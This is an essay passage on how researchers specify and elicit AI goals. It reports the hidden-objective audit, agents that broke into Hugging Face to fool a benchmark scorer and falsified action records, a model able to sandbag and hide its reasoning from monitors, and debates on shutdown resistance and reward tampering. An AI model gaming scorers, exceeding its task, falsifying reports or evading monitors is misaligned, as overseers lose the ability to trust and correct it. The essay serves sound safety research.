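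*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that when a model's choices form cycles, it may have several preference orderings rather than one unreliable ordering. Suppose a model uses one of three orderings at random for each question. From best to worst, they are kayak, horse, parrot; horse, parrot, kayak; and parrot, kayak, horse. It will prefer the kayak to the horse, the horse to the parrot, and the parrot to the kayak, each two thirds of the time. These majority preferences form a cycle, although every answer comes from a coherent ordering.

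If this is what happens, the model's optimisation power has no single value. If the three outcomes are equally likely at baseline and the model brings about the kayak, it scores 1.58 bits on the first of these orderings, 0 on the second and 0.58 on the third. Mazeika and colleagues found a low rate of cycles, which suggests that this is uncommon in the largest models they tested but doesn't rule out a mixture in which one ordering is much more common than the others.

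### Will a model work for what it prefers?

People usually try harder for things they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, which concerned policies and the number of lives saved across various countries, religions and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used for fitting.

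They then asked each model to write essays, summarise grant proposals, report on technical failures and translate from Chinese. They told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. They ran each task twice, once with an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking and once with an outcome near the bottom. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

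The judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives, the models did no better work than in a competition with nothing at stake. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to work hard, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time, which shows that the models could do better.

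The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did respond to some consequences. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this response may be a learned reaction to harmful requests rather than a sign that the models care about results.

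This is strong evidence against treating these fitted utilities as goals that drive the models' work. If a model works equally hard for outcomes at the top and bottom of its ranking, it isn't steering towards the top. The utilities may still predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and a model might have goals that their four sets of outcomes did not include.

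### Looking for a planted objective

We could avoid relying on a model's answers if we could find its goal by examining the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective to test whether investigators could find it this way. The objective was to do whatever would be rated highly by a reward model, a separate system that scores answers during training in place of human raters.

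Researchers first trained a language model on documents describing supposed errors in reward models, such as giving recipes a higher rating if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that it had learned to please reward models in general, rather than just to repeat the behaviours it had been rewarded for.

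Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only ask the model questions. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a general success rate or to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill.

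A planted objective is easier to verify than one that arises in training, because the experimenters know what they planted and can mark the teams' answers. They can also compare the model with a version that never had the special training. In this case, the training data contained documents about the errors that the model exploited. The CoinRun agents learned to run to the right-hand end without any document telling them to. If auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing, they can't tell whether it has no hidden objective or they missed one. If they find something, they have to check it by predicting how the model will behave in new situations.

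Even when experimenters plant an objective, they know for certain only how they trained the model, and CoinRun showed that a model can learn a different objective from the one intended. The errors that Marks and colleagues held back from training are therefore essential to the experiment, because without them the "hidden objective" would only describe the training.

### Reading goals from activations

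A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers often look for information in them with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations with the weights adjusted to predict something of interest. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the activations that its description produced. In larger models, the probes predicted the models' choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

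This shows that the activations contain information about how the model will rank outcomes. But the researchers trained the probes on the model's choices, so if those choices don't express a goal, the probes' predictions don't either. To predict what people will write, a model also needs information about which outcomes people consider good. A probe might pick up this information whether or not the model's goal is to bring about those outcomes. A better test would be to change the activations the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

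Arghal and colleagues also used probes to recover a rough map of the grid from their grid-navigating model's activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The map helps explain mistakes, since a model that heads for the wrong square may have the right goal but a poor map. But they had told the model where to go, so they already knew which square to look for. A model told to avoid that square would also need to track the square's position.

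To identify a goal from activations without already knowing it, we would need to distinguish "this is where the square is" from "this is where I am going", and both from "this is where the user wants me to go".

### Reading goals from written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, in a *chain of thought*, before they act. Investigators relied heavily on these chains of thought after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular security flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

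In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judges that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, although stealing the answers would be the more obvious motive. The investigators examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared.

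According to METR, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. They were confident of this, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had also worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. But they believed the scorer would read a record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help them fool it.

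This is an inference to the best explanation: we look for the motive that makes the evidence least surprising. It would be strange for the agents to keep searching after they had learned to produce the flags if they only wanted answers, but it makes sense if they wanted to fool the scorer. The written reasoning matters because it shows the agents' beliefs as well as their plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player left no such record, so her call fitted two opposite goals. The ExploitGym agents wrote down what they believed about the scorer. They were wrong, because OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to get round, so nobody could have worked out this motive from the actual rules.

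The explanation predicts that most of the agents would have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone if somebody had convinced them that the scorer checked only the flags. METR could not test this because it could not run the main model involved, an internal OpenAI model. Its evidence comes from what the agents did and wrote rather than from an experiment on their motives.

The agents' reasoning deserves some trust. They researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, but they seemed uninterested in hiding their thoughts and openly discussed cheating, apparently assuming that the scorer would not read their reasoning. However, about 7 per cent of the records contained falsified actions, though the examples that METR found were small tests. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

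Even if METR is right about the motive, the agents wanted to understand the scorer only so that they could fool it and pass, and we don't know whether they wanted to pass for its own sake. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which seems odd for an agent that cares only about its own score. But recruiters often looked for volunteers with little budget left, or told volunteers that they had already spoiled their own chances, so these volunteers may have had little to lose. METR also found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help one another.

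The agents' optimisation power depends on which goal we measure it against in this chain of means and ends. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. But they had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, the end of the period METR examined. The same attack therefore scores highly against the goal of getting into Hugging Face, and much lower against the goal that the break-in was meant to serve.

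### Systems that can tell when we are watching

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to break rules covertly. The training greatly reduced this behaviour in tests. But the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that the models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests.

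Written reasoning helped the researchers notice this problem, but a model may learn to leave such thoughts out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, says Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes hide its reasoning while carrying out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which says monitorability fell across most output lengths.

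OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do, rather than what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and saw no evidence that it hid reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

A model's ability to hide its reasoning matters even if the model has never used it, because it makes harmless-looking reasoning weaker evidence that the model is harmless. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a harmful goal, and that a harmless model's reasoning never suggests one. If a model with a harmful goal would reveal it in its reasoning 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing reduces the probability to about 1 per cent. If it would reveal the goal only 30 per cent of the time, finding nothing reduces the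 probability only to about 7 per cent. Reasoning that did reveal a harmful goal would be an equally strong warning in both cases.

A model that deliberately underperforms also looks weaker than it is, like the chess program that loses to a child on purpose. OpenAI concludes that it is important to develop ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their chains of thought.

### Is there an objective fact to find?

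Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internals can give an objective measure of goal-directedness. Some of their objections to behavioural tests use odd cases. If there is no cheese in a maze, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so we can't distinguish searching for it from wandering about. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is perfect for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole. These cases aren't strong objections, because MacDermott and colleagues' measure is zero when an agent can't affect the outcome, which is sensible if we take zero to mean that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

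Goals are harder to work out when there are two mice. One mouse sees the other moving away from the cheese. The other mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To work out what either mouse wants, we need to know what it believes about the other, including what it thinks the other believes about it. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations soon become unmanageable. This is a practical problem in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents influenced one another.

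Looking inside a system has different problems. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe trained on one may not work on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the system's surroundings. A mouse that has learned to find cheese might be aware only of looking for something yellow. If we examined only its brain, we might conclude that its goal is to find something yellow rather than cheese.

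Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the networks don't encode their goals directly, although they allow that the classifiers' own limitations may be responsible. The experiment seems too weak to support their conclusion. We could run each network on a few examples and see which task it had learned, so the weights must contain that information even though the classifiers failed to extract it.

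Even if every measurement depends on a chosen framework, we can still make testable predictions. Suppose that before moving the coin in CoinRun, we write down two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and expect the agent to act on its goal nine times out of ten. We test it in ten new levels where it can reach either one but not both. If it goes to the end nine times and the coin once, the results are about 43 million times more probable if its goal is the end than if its goal is the coin, which is about 25 bits of evidence. Anyone who starts with the same two candidates and error rate will get the same ratio.

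Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using goal-directedness measures as practical tools in this way, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. The assumptions here are the two candidate goals and the error rate. An agent that wanted to get as far as possible from its starting point would also go to the right-hand end, and we would detect this only if we added that goal to the list and tested the agent in a level that starts in the middle.

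## What a precise statement of a goal needs, for specifying it and for eliciting it

In CoinRun, we can write down "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" as candidate goals because the game has fixed positions, a single figure for the agent to control and a definite moment when the level ends. A kitchen has none of these, so designers who want a robot to keep mugs on the shelf have to decide whether that means at the end of the day or all day long, what counts as a mug, whether a helper that the robot builds counts as part of the robot, and whether the robot may change its mind. These decisions are part of *goal specification*, which means stating a goal precisely enough to build or train a system to pursue it. *Goal elicitation*, which means finding out what a system's own goal is, requires the same decisions, because an examiner who hasn't made them has no definite goal to report.

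### What the goal ranks

Suppose the robot leaves a mug on the shelf all Monday. On Tuesday it juggles with the mug for an hour and puts it back before six o'clock, when its owner gets home. On Wednesday it throws the mug away and tapes a photograph of the shelf over its camera. A goal that ranks *states* of the kitchen at six o'clock ranks Monday and Tuesday equally and counts Wednesday as a failure. A goal that ranks whole *histories* can rank Tuesday below Monday because of the juggling. A goal that ranks *observations* may treat all three days alike, because the camera shows a mug on a shelf every evening. An examiner who has seen only days like Monday can't tell which of these goals the robot has, and training the robot only on such days gives it no reason to acquire one rather than another.

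Observations are the easiest of the three to define a goal on. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that an agent's possible observations stay the same however much it revises its theory of the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, maximises a reward signal that is part of what it observes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world. The reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

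We can write a training score that depends on what a webcam shows, but Yudkowsky says in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) that we don't know how to direct a system trained this way at the actual paperclips that cause the image. The post includes an exchange between him and Stuart Russell.

Reading a goal from a system's internals also requires knowing which stored values can be set freely and which are determined by the others. Jessica Taylor gives the example of a system that stores a value for each of three situations, called start, left and right. From the start it can move left or right, and then it stays there. The values of left and right can be anything, but the value of the start has to equal the larger of the two, since the system can choose where to go. Only the values of left and right therefore express what the system wants. An examiner who treated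 all three values as preferences would misread the goal, and a designer who changed only the value of the start would make the system plan badly without changing its goal. The free values are easy to identify in this example, but this becomes much harder when situations form loops or endless chains.

### The concepts in which the goal is stated

Taylor also imagines an agent that believes in Newtonian physics watching another agent that understands quantum mechanics and keeps building quantum computers. The Newtonian agent has no concept of a quantum computer and sees only intricate arrangements of matter. It might conclude that the other agent has a strong and very specific preference for those arrangements, and miss the possibility that they are only a means to something else. People could make the same mistake when they examine a system that has a better theory of the world than they do.

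Designers also face this problem when they specify an agent's goal. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. De Blanc describes an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain them at all. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent can't plan until it finds a way to apply its old goal to its new model.

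De Blanc proposes a method for simple models with a finite number of hidden states. In these models, each action moves the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensor readings. The method looks for a map from the new model to the old one that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by that distribution.

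The method searches for a map and a reverse map together. It translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The method makes the same comparison in the opposite direction and for the sensor readings. It looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total disagreement, measured by KL divergence.

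De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at either end, but the inner squares look alike. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs matched the ends with the ends, and matched the new middle square with each of the two old inner squares about half the time. The right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 in the new model and every other square has 0, as one would hope. The result would be less clear if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, because that square would still be worth 1 but the middle square would be worth about 0.5.

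We can use de Blanc's reverse map to elicit a goal. Suppose a system knows that there are five squares and wants to stand on the middle one, while its examiner believes that there are four. The map turns the system's utilities into about 0.27 and 0.28 for the examiner's two inner squares and 0 for the ends. Since utilities have no fixed scale, the examiner would conclude that the system wants to avoid the ends and hardly cares which inner square it stands on. If all five squares are equally likely at baseline, standing on the middle one scores 2.32 bits on the system's own goal, but only 0.74 bits on the goal of avoiding the ends.

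De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to finite models with the same sensors and actions, and takes too much computation for large ones. *Natural Latents* (2025) has a more general result for two agents who make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain their observations with different concepts. It gives conditions that guarantee one agent's concept is a function of the other's, and if the conditions hold approximately, so does the guarantee. Roughly, the concept must account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and we must be able to work it out from any one of those parts. For example, a thermometer at either end of a well-stirred tank of water is enough to find the water's temperature, and once we know the temperature, a reading at one end doesn't help us predict the reading at the other.

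This is encouraging for concepts like temperature, but it is less clear that "a fair outcome" or "what the user meant" meets the conditions. The result also doesn't show whether a system that has a concept uses it in its goal. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that having the concept makes this more likely. Evolution couldn't make humans aim for genetic fitness, because people had no concept of it until recently, while language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training.

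Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models of the world, which contain things like tables and chairs rather than quarks, so people's values can survive a revolution in physics. A designer who states a goal in terms of mugs rather than atoms gets some of the same protection. But Demski and Garrabrant would also like to know what happens to values when the high-level model changes.

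### Where the agent ends and the world begins

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller and observes only on the screen. He can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into results, and he doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is in the same position. Emmy, like any real machine, lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, made of the same materials, and able to alter herself.

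What a goal means depends on where the boundary between agent and world is drawn. Suppose designers tell a robot never to drop a mug, and it builds a helper that drops them. The robot has broken the rule if the helper counts as part of the robot, but not if it counts as part of the world. An examiner who sees the robot handle every mug with care, and then sees the helper drop them, can't tell whether the robot has failed to protect mugs or succeeded in never dropping one itself.

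An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world can also act against its goal without making any ordinary mistake. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that wants only money can take $5 or $10. It knows its own program, and it searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. Consider the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore guarantee that the statement was true. By Löb's theorem, any statement is provable if we can prove that a proof of it would guarantee its truth. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

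Someone watching the agent would conclude that it prefers $5 to $10. More computing time would not correct its choice. To attribute the right goal to it, we need to know how it reasons about actions it won't take. To build an agent that reliably takes the $10, designers need a sound way for it to do that reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant regard finding one as an open problem.

### Whether the goal stays fixed

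The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that advanced systems will have one fixed goal. A 2022 essay by nostalgebraist asked why so many arguments about AI assume a mind in which a single goal directs all the abilities and none of them can revise it. People use the same intelligence to pursue their aims and to reconsider them. An agent that already judges its future by a fixed goal has a reason to protect that goal, because a future self with a different goal would be less likely to achieve it. This is the usual reply to nostalgebraist's question, but it doesn't show that training will produce such an agent.

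Carlsmith describes a simpler way one utility function can fail to fit an agent. An agent with a rule against lying may refuse to lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. If we assume it wants to tell as few lies as possible, we will predict the wrong choice. If the two choices are equally likely at baseline, refusing scores 0 bits on the goal of telling as few lies as possible and 1 bit on the goal of not lying now. We can still give the agent a utility function at each moment, but tomorrow's will be about tomorrow's lies. Carlsmith argues that the usual theorems about consistent preferences don't rule this out.

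A system may also contain several goals. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that builds houses and delegates the stairs to a part of itself. If that part's only goal is to build stairs, it may work against the rest of the agent. It should pursue stairs only as part of a house, but it should not need the whole goal of building houses, because the agent delegated the stairs to simplify the problem. An examiner who found the part that plans stairs might mistake its goal for that of the whole system.

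If a system's goal changes, an examiner can report only its present goal and, with luck, how that goal changes. Designers need to specify which changes they would accept. A robot should probably change what it does if it learns that its owner prefers glasses to mugs, but not if it decides after much thought that kitchens are unimportant.

### Why each task needs the other

Suppose designers have stated exactly what they want and trained a robot to pursue it. To confirm that the robot acquired this goal, they have to find out what its goal is, because good behaviour in training isn't enough evidence. Now suppose that examiners have no such statement and discover that a robot wants every flat surface in the kitchen to be clear by six o'clock. They can't say whether this is a success until somebody states what the robot was supposed to want, including whether it may clear a surface by throwing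 things away. In the hidden-objective audits, the experimenters could mark the answers only because they had written the objective themselves.

This dependence need not stop progress, because a partial statement of the goal is enough for a partial test. Designers who are sure only that the robot should never break a mug to save time can test that much, and the results may show them what else to specify. Testing is harder for situations that are too dangerous to stage. *Giving AIs safe motivations* proposes making sure that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, then using its behaviour there as evidence of how it will behave on dangerous ones. This evidence is useful only if the AI isn't behaving well just to mislead its examiners, so the plan also requires ways to prevent that. The essay calls it a key open question whether people can supervise AI systems well enough, even on safe inputs.

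### Why the tolerable error shrinks

Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, can make a stand-in for a goal fail:

- *Regressional*: the stand-in is only loosely related to the goal. If we choose basketball players by height alone, they will on average play less well than their height suggests.
- *Causal*: the stand-in goes with the goal but doesn't produce it. Carrying an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
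- *Extremal*: the stand-in works in ordinary cases but fails in the unusual ones that a strong optimiser reaches.
- *Adversarial*: another agent manipulates the stand-in.

They say that these failures tend to appear in this order as optimisation power grows. So a stated goal that works well with a weak optimiser may fail with a strong one.

The number of errors we can tolerate in a stated goal falls quickly as optimisation power rises. Suppose a machine can choose among 1,024 plans, and the stated goal scores them all correctly except for a few bad plans, which are worthless but get the top score. We will accept at most a 5 per cent chance that the machine chooses a bad plan. If it picks at random from the top half, which guarantees at least 1 bit of optimisation power, we can tolerate 25 bad plans, because 25 out of 512 is just under 5 per cent. If it picks at random from the top 64, for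 at least 4 bits, we can tolerate only 3. If it picks at random from the top 16, for at least 6 bits, even one bad plan is too many. A machine that always takes the plan with the highest score will choose a bad one if there is one.

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* generalises this reasoning. It picks at random from the best fraction *f* of a set of options that we trust on average. If the average error over the whole set is at most *c*, the quantiliser overestimates its choice by at most *c*/*f* on average, because at worst all the error is in the options it picks from. With *b* bits of optimisation power, *f* is 2^(−*b*), so the limit is *c* × 2^*b*. To keep the same guarantee, we must halve the average error for every extra bit. If we allow an average overestimate of 0.05, then at 20 bits the average error must be at most about one 21-millionth.

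This is a worst case. If the scoring errors were unrelated to which plans scored highly, the bad plans would be no more common among the top 16 than elsewhere. But selecting for high scores favours errors that raise the score, so it is reasonable to fear the worst case. Knowing how the errors arise can help a great deal. Demski and Garrabrant consider options whose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and whose scores are always either 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. Choosing the highest score then selects mainly for the error. But a score near 11 almost certainly means a true value near 1, so someone who knows about the error can remove nearly all of it, provided their account of the error is right.

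To use a quantiliser, somebody has to supply the trusted set of options and estimate its average error. Whoever controls *f* will be tempted to reduce it to get better results. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to build successors that hold back in the same way.

Better training doesn't remove the problem if the stated goal is wrong, because the more exactly an AI acquires that goal, the more it exploits the goal's errors. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers a future kind of AI whose training keeps bringing its motives closer to its reward function. If human feedback is part of the reward, motives that fit the reward too closely may lead the AI to force people to give good feedback.

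### Pointing at what people want

Designers who can't write out what they value might instead build a system that learns it. Demski and Garrabrant begin with a button that the designers press to reward the system when they like what it does. A capable enough system will see that controlling the button brings more reward than pleasing the designers. Building the button into the system, as a box that assigns rewards to events, doesn't help if the system's goal is still to get high rewards from the box.

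Daniel Dewey suggested a change that does help. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and uses the box to score that prediction now, instead of trying to get high numbers from the box in future. A plan to tamper with the box must then get a good score from the box before any tampering. This agent contains the same box as the original agent, but it ranks outcomes rather than its own future rewards.

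The designers still have to decide what the box should value. If it values giving people what they want, the agent has to identify people correctly, and might find it easier to change what they want than to provide it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. They call for "stable pointers to value", which refer to what people value without giving the system a reason to tamper with it. They credit Everitt and colleagues with showing that the source of feedback matters. If the feedback about a kitchen comes from a camera inside it, a photograph placed over the camera can make all seem well. The system can still learn the truth if feedback also comes from elsewhere, such as from a neighbour looking through the window.

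*Assistance games*, which Russell's research centre at Berkeley develops, are an attempt at such a pointer. The machine's goal is to maximise a human's utility function, which it doesn't know and has to infer from what the human does. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of a babysitting robot with orders to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother is barricading the door. A robot with fixed orders would try to get past her, while one playing an assistance game would infer that she doesn't want the children to go.

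The same uncertainty is supposed to make the machine accept being switched off. Suppose it thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone shouts and reaches for the switch, which rules out blue paperclips. If red paperclips are worthless to someone who wants yellow staples, and yellow staples are worthless to someone who wants red paperclips, then making either one has an expected utility of 0.5, and making half of each gives 0.5 for certain. If the machine lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want themselves, so it should accept if it expects their efforts to be worth more than 0.5. With thousands of possibilities instead of two, its own guess would be worth far less, so it should defer even more readily.

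Yudkowsky's institute objects that the machine could instead resist being switched off, gather all the evidence it can use, and then act on what it has learned. By the machine's own standards, this is worth nearly 1, which is better than deferring. Once it has learned everything it thinks worth learning, it has no further reason to defer, a problem called *fully updated deference*. If its method of inferring human goals was slightly wrong, it will end up with the wrong goal and defend it. In the post's example, the machine asks people their favourite colour, hears "red", and fills the universe with red paperclips.

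Russell replied that this example assumes a machine that starts out certain that people want paperclips or staples, and that nobody should build such a machine. A machine with reasonable uncertainty would act cautiously and ask permission. If its final goal were close enough to the right one to give people 99.9 per cent of the possible value, people would still do far better than without its help. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expects that any rule people now know how to state would leave the machine with a goal far from human values.

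The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether the machine could end up with a mistaken view of human goals that nothing could correct. This seems right, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports Yudkowsky's side, because human behaviour alone doesn't determine the rule for inferring human goals from it. Russell's 99.9 per cent is the value that remains after the machine has optimised, so the result he describes would be good. But the example of the 1,024 plans shows that a goal can be right about almost every plan and still lead to a worthless one.

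Russell has a better answer to the complaint that assistance games merely replace the problem of stating human values with the problem of stating a rule for learning them. If someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, he says, writing down a correct algorithm is real progress. Yudkowsky agrees that a good rule would be much simpler than the values it learned, but says nobody knows one. Before the machine stopped accepting correction, we would also need to know what goal it had learned, which again requires elicitation.

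### Written rules of conduct

AI companies publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own rules override instructions from businesses that use its models, and those override instructions from individual users. By the end of that year, the Model Spec also told models to pursue only goals that follow from these instructions, not to treat survival or resources as ends in themselves, and to keep within an agreed scope when they work on their own. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on good judgement than on rules, but it includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. These restrict only Claude's own actions. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the prohibition doesn't require it to prevent attacks by others.

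Much of what these documents specify therefore concerns actions rather than outcomes. They are written in ordinary English, and their writers rely on the model to understand phrases such as "agreed scope" the way they intended. This is reasonable, since language models are good at this kind of interpretation. But training a model on a document doesn't guarantee that the document becomes the model's goal, so developers still have to check what the model learned.

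In the attack on Hugging Face, the written statement of the agents' task shows that they exceeded it, but not whether they misunderstood the limits or ignored them. Their open discussion of cheating makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but that evidence came from their reasoning rather than from the statement.

### How much rigour does safety require?

Researchers in *agent foundations*, who look for a mathematical theory of what agents are, think that an exact account of goals is necessary. Demski and Garrabrant write that if we build a successor more intelligent than ourselves, it might be malicious, and we also don't know what it would mean for it not to be. Yudkowsky says that any rule for learning human values stated in English will be either too vague to mean anything or fatal. They have a good argument from Goodhart's law. If some failures appear only at high optimisation power,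 testing weaker systems won't reveal them, so we need a reason to trust a stated goal before a powerful system pursues it.

Carlsmith accepts that if a powerful system optimises extremely hard for long-term values that are slightly wrong, the result will be roughly worthless to us, but he denies that we have to build such a system. His *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets two aims: to avoid losing control and to get the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Neither requires an AI whose values people would trust to rearrange the universe. He would rather build systems that follow instructions safely, and he points out that even an AI with perfect long-term values might take over the world to realise them.

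Carlsmith thinks the motives that matter most for this purpose are those that make an AI reject harmful actions. An AI that makes money for its owner needs to care enough about the law not to break it, but it doesn't need to share its owner's hopes for the distant future. Its motives can be very different from a human's as long as it behaves safely in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they are fooled by some pictures that would never fool a person. He would also limit the harmful options available to the AI, so that its motives don't have to be strong enough to resist every temptation.

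This is persuasive for systems of moderate power, which are Carlsmith's main concern. In the example of the 1,024 plans, a machine that optimised weakly could tolerate 25 mistakes. But rules about actions also become less reliable under strong optimisation. Suppose an AI looks for the most profitable plan that involves no lying, and its concept of lying misses just one plan, which is to cheat people without telling them anything false. If that plan is the most profitable, an AI that searches thoroughly will choose it. Carlsmith discusses this as the problem of the *nearest unblocked neighbour*, in which an AI barred from one harmful method finds a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. He regards it as a real concern, especially when an AI has many ways to gain power.

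Carlsmith also admits that strange motives would make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations. Developers who follow his approach don't need a complete statement of human values, but they still have to find out whether the AI's aversion to harmful actions will hold where they can't test it. Agent-foundations researchers don't yet have a theory for predicting this. Carlsmith thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down chances to gain power over people. If people have to do so at first, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement.
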